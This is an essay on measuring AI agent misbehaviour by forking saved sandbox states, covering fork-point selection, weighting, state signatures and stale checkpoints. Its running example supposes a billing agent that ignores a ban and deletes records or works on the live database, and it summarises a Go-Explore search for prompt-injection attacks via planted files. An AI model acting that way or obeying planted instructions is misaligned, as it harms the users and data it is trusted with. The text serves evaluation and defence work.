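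Ordinary comparisons between agents are often less precise than this. In Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka's experiment, the typical standard deviation between identical runs (0.0107) was larger than the whole spread between the six combinations' averages (0.0095). Comparisons with three runs of each put the weaker combination ahead 28% to 44% of the time. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka estimate that telling the agents apart would take about 39 to 113 runs of each. Pairing could reduce these numbers only for changes a tester can make at the fork, because two different agents would not produce the same history.

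The assumption that the reminder works equally well in every state is doubtful. It may help where the agent has forgotten the ban but do nothing where the agent remembers the ban and has decided to ignore it. If the reminder's effect varies between states with a standard deviation of 15 points, the standard error of the paired design at ρ = 0.1 rises from 5.0 to 6.9 points. Sampling more states reduces this added variance, but running more continuations per state doesn't.

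If the effect were the same in every state, the most efficient design would be a single state with 240 continuations of each version, which gives a standard error of 4.0 points. Snijders' formulas lead to the same design. But a tester with one state can't check whether the effect is the same elsewhere, and might conclude that the reminder works in general when it works only in that state. With ten states, the tester can calculate the difference for each state and base the error bar on the spread of the ten differences, which accounts for variation in the effect. The result then applies to states like those ten.

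## Which states should be forked, and what do forks miss?

More continuations make the estimate for a saved state more precise, but they say nothing about situations that no saved run reached. Suppose that in one run in 200, the billing agent copies the wrong address into its script early on, and from then on it works on the live customer database instead of the test copy. The chance that at least one of ten saved runs contains this mistake is

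```
1 − (1 − 1/200)^10  =  4.9%
```

About 95% of the time, all ten of the tester's states come from runs on the test copy. The tester would need 598 runs to have a 95% chance of saving at least one with the mistake. At $40 each, those runs would cost about $24,000.

Extra continuations help only if the agent can still get into the dangerous state after the fork. The agent chooses the address early, so a continuation from turn 140 of a safe run will almost never contain the mistake. If the agent instead had a 1 in 1,000 chance of making the mistake in any ten turns, 480 ten-turn continuations would have a 38% chance of showing it at least once.

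Liu and colleagues saw a similar limit when they searched for solutions to coding tasks. With GPT-5.6 Luna, four continuations from chosen turns of each failed attempt raised the share of solved tasks to 75.2%, and 32 continuations raised it only to 77.9%. For each task, all 32 started from turns of the same failed attempt.

### Random turns and fixed intervals

The easiest way to avoid a biased choice is to pick the turn before the run starts. If the tester forks every run at turn 100 and lets each continuation run to its end, the average over all runs equals the agent's overall rate, as long as runs that finish before turn 100 are counted by their actual outcomes. This works because each continuation is another way the run could have gone, so replacing one ending with several equally natural ones doesn't change the average.

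If the tester pools the turns from all finished runs and picks fork points at random, a run of 400 turns supplies four times as many fork points as a run of 100. Agents that get stuck have longer runs, so the saved states would contain too many stuck agents. Drawing the turn number at random before each run starts avoids this.

Forking at fixed intervals, such as every 20 turns, makes it easy to see roughly where behaviour changes. It can miss a situation that lasts only a few turns, such as the period between the disk filling up and the agent freeing some space.

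Checkpoints scheduled at fixed time intervals also tend to cluster in long turns. METR's Hawk platform takes a checkpoint every ten minutes. Suppose a run has ninety ten-second turns and one turn in which the agent waits half an hour for a copying job. That turn takes up two thirds of the time, so about two thirds of the checkpoints fall due during it. The software can save only between turns, so these checkpoints all produce the same state, and the ninety quick turns share the remaining one or two.

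### Forking where the model is uncertain

A tester can also look for turns at which the agent might easily have done something else. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Branching Policy Optimization*, use this idea to train agents. For each task, the agent first completes one run. The software then measures how uncertain the model was at the start of each new action, using the entropy of its first token:

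```
H  =  − Σ p(a) log p(a)
```

p(a) is the probability of token a. With a 70% chance of one token and a 30% chance of another, the entropy H is 0.61. With 99% and 1%, it is 0.06. The software goes back to the turns with the highest entropy, restores the sandbox, and lets the agent continue several times from each one. Training then reinforces an action according to how much better it turned out than the other actions taken from the same state.

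He and colleagues compared ways of choosing these turns on WebShop, a simulated online shop where the agent has to find and buy a described product. The figures are success rates after training a model with 7 billion parameters:

| Turns chosen for forking | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| Lowest entropy | 60.8% |
| No forking, same number of attempts | 62.4% |
| Random | 64.5% |
| Equally spaced | 65.2% |
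| Highest entropy | 67.8% |
| Largest differences in outcome, as judged by a separate network | 68.4% |

Each figure is an average over three training runs with a standard deviation of 1.2 to 1.7 points, so the difference between random and equally spaced turns means little. Forking at confident turns did worst because it produced nearly identical continuations.

These results are about training, and testers have other concerns. The rule measures uncertainty about the next token, which may be unrelated to the outcome. A model that could begin its message with either "I" or "Let" has high entropy at that point but may do the same thing either way. A state in which the agent has a 99% chance of deleting the records has low entropy, so the rule would skip it. The tester doesn't need a hundred continuations from that state, because the original run has usually shown what the agent does there.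 But the state still has to count towards the overall rate, and an average over high-entropy turns leaves it out.

He and colleagues also prove by how much a shared past makes comparisons less noisy, here for K siblings and K fresh runs:

```
variance with siblings  =  variance with fresh runs  −  K/(K − 1) × Var(V)
```

V is the expected outcome from a saved state, so Var(V) is the variance between saved states, called τ² in the previous section. Training benefits from removing this variance, but a tester who wants the agent's overall rate has to measure it. That requires fork points from more than one run of each task.

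*Contrastive Branch Policy Optimization* (2026), another training method that forks at uncertain points, treats this concentration as a flaw. It gives every problem a fixed number of attempts, lowers the priority of further forks on the same path or at the same point, and replaces any unused forks with complete runs from the beginning. Testers could also replace unused forks with fresh runs, each of which might reach a situation that the saved runs missed.

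### Choosing with hindsight

Once a run has ended, a person or a model can read it and pick the turn that looks most important. In *Shepherd* (Yu, Chong and colleagues, 2026), a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.7, reads the agent's whole transcript and final score, then names a turn to return to and a command to run there. The software starts several continuations from that turn and runs the command in one of them.

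They checked Opus 4.7's choices on a few short transcripts they wrote by hand. In one, the agent misspells a package name in its first command and everything after that fails, and Opus 4.7 chose turn 1. In a larger experiment, they used the method to train two models, which solved 39.4% and 37.2% of tasks on Terminal-Bench 2.0, compared with 34.2% and 33.8% after ordinary GRPO training. Neither test shows that Opus 4.7 chooses better than chance, because they wrote the transcripts to have a fairly clear answer and the training experiment had no version that forked at random turns.

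Liu and colleagues compared both approaches with their own system, SPROUT, on three existing benchmarks, using Qwen3.8-27B. The figures are the shares of tasks solved at least once:

| Benchmark | Four fresh attempts | Highest entropy | Stronger model chooses | SPROUT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSWE | 71.7% | 71.7% | 67.3% | 78.6% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 66.3% | 76.4% | 79.8% | 89.9% |
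| SWE-bench Pro v2 Hard | 88.2% | 90.2% | 78.4% | 94.1% |

Forking at turns chosen by a stronger model solved fewer tasks than four fresh attempts on two of the three benchmarks. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the choice of turn, because SPROUT also uses feedback from the task's tests. But the model judges in Shen and colleagues' experiment rarely found the decisive step either.

Even a perfect judge would bias an estimate of the overall rate if it looked only at failures. Suppose 100 runs of the billing test reach turn 100, and in 20 of them the agent has noted by then that the old records look obsolete. With the note, the agent goes on to delete the records 60% of the time, and without it, 5%:

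| | Runs | Chance of deletion | Deletions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With the note | 20 | 60% | 12 |
| Without the note | 80 | 5% | 4 |
| Total | 100 | 16% | 16 |

Of the 16 runs that ended in a deletion, 12 contain the note at turn 100. If the tester forks all 16 at that turn, the continuations delete the records about 46% of the time, almost three times the true rate. The continuations are genuine, but the rate is too high because they start from unusual runs.

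A rule that uses only what has happened up to the fork avoids this problem. *TraceGraph* (2026) forks coding agents when a failure detector fires. It saves the files and conversation, then compares three kinds of continuation: one with no change, one with a higher temperature, and one with a short note about the likely error based on the agent's recent log. A tester could use such a detector to estimate an overall failure rate. If it fired in 30% of runs, and 40% of continuations from those points went wrong, these runs would add 12 percentage points to the rate, and the other 70% would add their own failures. However, a detector limits the search to the kinds of trouble its designers expected.

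The same idea can fix the entropy rule. Finding the turn with the highest entropy requires the whole run, but a tester can fork at the first turn whose entropy exceeds a threshold set in advance.

### Weighting the states

A tester may have good reasons to choose unusual states, since that is where the failures are. The overall rate is still recoverable if the tester knows how likely the selection rule was to pick each state. If π_i is that probability and y_i is the rate of misbehaviour measured from state i, then

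```
overall rate  ≈  Σ ( y_i / π_i )  /  Σ ( 1 / π_i )
```

Suppose the company already has the 100 saved states from the last example. The tester forks 10 of the 20 states with the note and 10 of the 80 without it, choosing at random within each group. A plain average of the 20 measured rates would be 32.5%. But a state with the note had a 1 in 2 chance of selection, so its weight is 2, and a state without it had a 1 in 8 chance, so its weight is 8:

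```
(10 × 2 × 60%  +  10 × 8 × 5%) / (10 × 2  +  10 × 8)  =  16%
```

Splitting methods, which engineers use to estimate the probability of rare events, apply such weights in stages. If one state produces five copies, each copy carries a fifth of the original's weight.

The formula works only if every state has some chance of being selected. If the rule never picks low-entropy states, no weighting can correct for their absence. The estimate is also sensitive to states with large weights. For example, if one of the ten states without the note had a deletion rate of 60% instead of 5%, the estimate would rise from 16% to about 20%.

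The calculation should exclude continuations in which Opus 4.7 supplies a command or a reviewer writes the first step, because they show what the agent does after that intervention. The proof by He and colleagues that comparisons between siblings are unbiased also assumes that the agent reached the state through its own choices.

### When are two states of an agent the same?

Go-Explore chooses states by novelty, returning to those the agent has seldom visited. This is a reasonable way to look for rare failures, but it gets harder as the archive grows. Carlson proves that if the scores of all cells in the archive stay within a fixed ratio of one another, the chance that the next attempt enters a particular hidden area is at most a constant divided by the number of cells. *Intelligent Go-Explore* (2025), which Carlson describes, instead lets a language model choose the states and actions,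 which requires a model call for every decision.

Measuring novelty also requires a definition of "the same state". For games, Go-Explore could treat two states as the same if their shrunken screen images matched. An agent's state is spread across a long conversation and a computer full of files, with no screen image that summarises it.

*Large Empirical Case Study* (Bhatt, Wood and colleagues, 2026) tried out some definitions while adapting Go-Explore for security tests. It tested GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model released in July 2024, 18 months before the study appeared. The agent could use files, a command line, email and the web. Some of the files contained planted instructions, an attack known as prompt injection, to test whether the agent would follow them. The software searched as Go-Explore does, but tried new user messages instead of random game moves.

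Bhatt and colleagues identified each state by a signature, a short code computed from selected features, and grouped states with the same signature into one cell. The simplest signature used only the names of the tools that the agent had called. When GPT-4o-mini refused, it called no tools, so the signature was the same whatever the user had asked for. The researchers report that 96% of the attack intents ended up in one cell, though they don't explain how they measured this. The archive would then treat many different requests as one cell that it had already explored.

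Their fuller signature added the tools' arguments and outputs and the last three messages, so that refusals of different requests went into different cells. But changing one word in a message also changes the signature, so the archive may fill up with states that differ only in wording. Ecoffet and colleagues faced the same choice between coarse and fine cells in Pitfall.

Bhatt and colleagues compared the two signatures using five random seeds, which set the random choices in the search. Each search lasted 90 seconds. The table shows how many alerts the security detector raised:

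| Seed | Tool names only | Fuller signature |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 42 | 2 | 16 |
| 123 | 0 | 0 |
| 456 | 1 | 1 |
| 789 | 3 | 4 |
| 1337 | 3 | 2 |
| Average | 1.8 | 4.6 |

The fuller signature's average is more than twice as high only because of seed 42. Without that seed, both averages are 1.75. Alerts are also a poor measure of success, since Bhatt and colleagues estimate that 70% to 90% of all alerts in the study were false alarms. They counted an attack as verified only if planted text led directly to a dangerous operation that succeeded. Their list of experiments shows no verified attacks among the 16 alerts for seed 42.

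They nevertheless recommend the simple signature, because a search that used it found six verified attacks and searches with more detailed signatures found none. The evidence for this is weak. The successful search ran for 150 seconds instead of 90, had a filter against suspicious prompts switched on, and made 411 tool calls, compared with 84 for the fuller signature. It also used only one seed, and results can vary even when the seed doesn't. Three 60-second searches that started with the same seed seem to have raised 7, 0 and 0 alerts, presumably because the model's own answers vary.

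In another experiment, Bhatt and colleagues ran up to 100 independent agents with different seeds for 60 seconds each. Without the filter, the first 20 or so agents found four types of attack. The next 80 found no new types, although the total number of attacks rose from 10 to 54. With the filter, the agents found only one type, no matter how many ran. Reporting only the 54 attacks, without saying that they fell into four types, would make the search seem much broader than it was.

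More than four types may exist despite the levelling-off, because all the agents had the same tools, planted files and time limit, and a detector can recognise only types it has a rule for. The experiment also doesn't measure how quickly forks from one saved state stop finding new types, because each agent began its search separately, with its own archive. Forks would probably stop finding new types sooner, since they share a history as well as an environment.

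No search in the study lasted more than three minutes, and all used only seed 42 except those in the signature comparison and the 100-agent experiment. Bhatt and colleagues mention that a less safety-trained model, gpt-oss-20b, produced 132 to 144 attacks, but they left it out of the study. Their results are therefore weak evidence of how a current model would behave hours into a job.

### Estimating how much is missing

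For tests of misbehaviour, it probably helps to build the signature from the few facts that matter to the question. In the billing test, these might be whether a backup exists, whether the ban on deleting records is still in the agent's context, and whether the agent is connected to the live database. These three yes-or-no facts give eight cells, and refusals would no longer share a cell unless they came from the same kind of situation.

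Such cells also let the tester correct for favoring novel states. Suppose 15 ordinary runs fall into six cells, with 5, 4, 3, 1, 1 and 1 runs in each. The tester forks one state from each cell and finds that the agent deletes the records 90% of the time in one of the cells with a single run, and never in the others. The average across the six cells is 15%, but weighting each cell by its share of ordinary runs gives 6%. This assumes that the forked state is typical of its cell, so the tester should pick it at random. Go-Explore instead keeps the best state in each cell.

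The same counts give a rough idea of how much the tester hasn't seen. By the Good-Turing estimate, the chance that the next run falls into a new cell is about the number of cells with exactly one run divided by the number of runs, which here is 3/15, or 20%. This is imprecise with only 15 runs, and it depends on how finely the signature divides the states. But if many cells have been visited only once, the tester should spend the next $40 on a fresh run.

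### Saved states that go stale

A saved state is a sample from one version of an agent running in one version of its environment. When the developer replaces the model, the old states may no longer be typical of those the agent reaches, even if the new model behaves the same way in each of them.

In the earlier example of 100 billing runs, 20% contain the note about obsolete records and the overall deletion rate is 16%. If the new model still deletes the records in 60% of runs with the note and 5% of runs without it, but writes the note in only 5% of its runs, its true deletion rate is about 8%. A tester who reuses the old states will measure 16% again and conclude that nothing has changed. Reusing them can also underestimate the rate if the new model gets into situations that the old one never reached. Only runs by the new model can show how often it reaches each kind of state.

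Changes to the tools cause a different problem. Suppose the database client now asks for confirmation before deleting anything, but the saved conversation shows it deleting temporary files without asking. The agent then sees a familiar command behave differently partway through its job, which wouldn't happen to a user who started with the new client. If the tester restores the old client along with the rest of the sandbox, the test is consistent but measures a product the company no longer uses.

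Outside services also change, whatever the tester does with the sandbox. *L3M* (2026), a system for running agents, can start a new agent from any point in another agent's log, but it can't take back code that the original agent has already sent to a remote server. A month later, other people may have built on that code or deleted it, but the saved conversation will still describe it as new.

Old states are still useful for checking whether a known failure has gone away. However, the more often developers adjust an agent until it passes on the same fifteen states, the less they can learn from those states about how it behaves in others. Setting aside some states that the developers never see would reduce this problem, but those states also become outdated.

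### Trouble after the continuation ends

Ten turns are enough for the billing test only if the agent acts quickly. Suppose the agent has a 1% chance of deleting the records in each turn after the disk fills up. About 10% of ten-turn continuations would show a deletion, compared with 63% of hundred-turn continuations.

He and colleagues avoid this by running every continuation to the end, because their tasks give a reward only then. For the billing agent, that would cost another $40 per continuation. Finishing one continuation in ten, chosen at random, is cheaper and adds about $380 for 100 continuations. If the long continuations contain many more deletions than the short ones, ten turns were too few.

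Some effects appear only after the agent has stopped working. For example, an agent might schedule a clean-up job that deletes records at midnight. If the continuation ends at noon and the tester discards the sandbox, the job never runs, and a scoring program that checks for deleted records would find none. To catch this, the tester can inspect the sandbox for scheduled jobs, or keep it, set its clock forward to the next morning and check whether the records are still there.

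An agent may also write notes that later runs will read. If it records that "old billing records are safe to remove", its own run can end without any deletion, and another agent may delete the records weeks later because of the note. Continuing the first run won't show this failure, so the tester has to start a new run with those notes in place.
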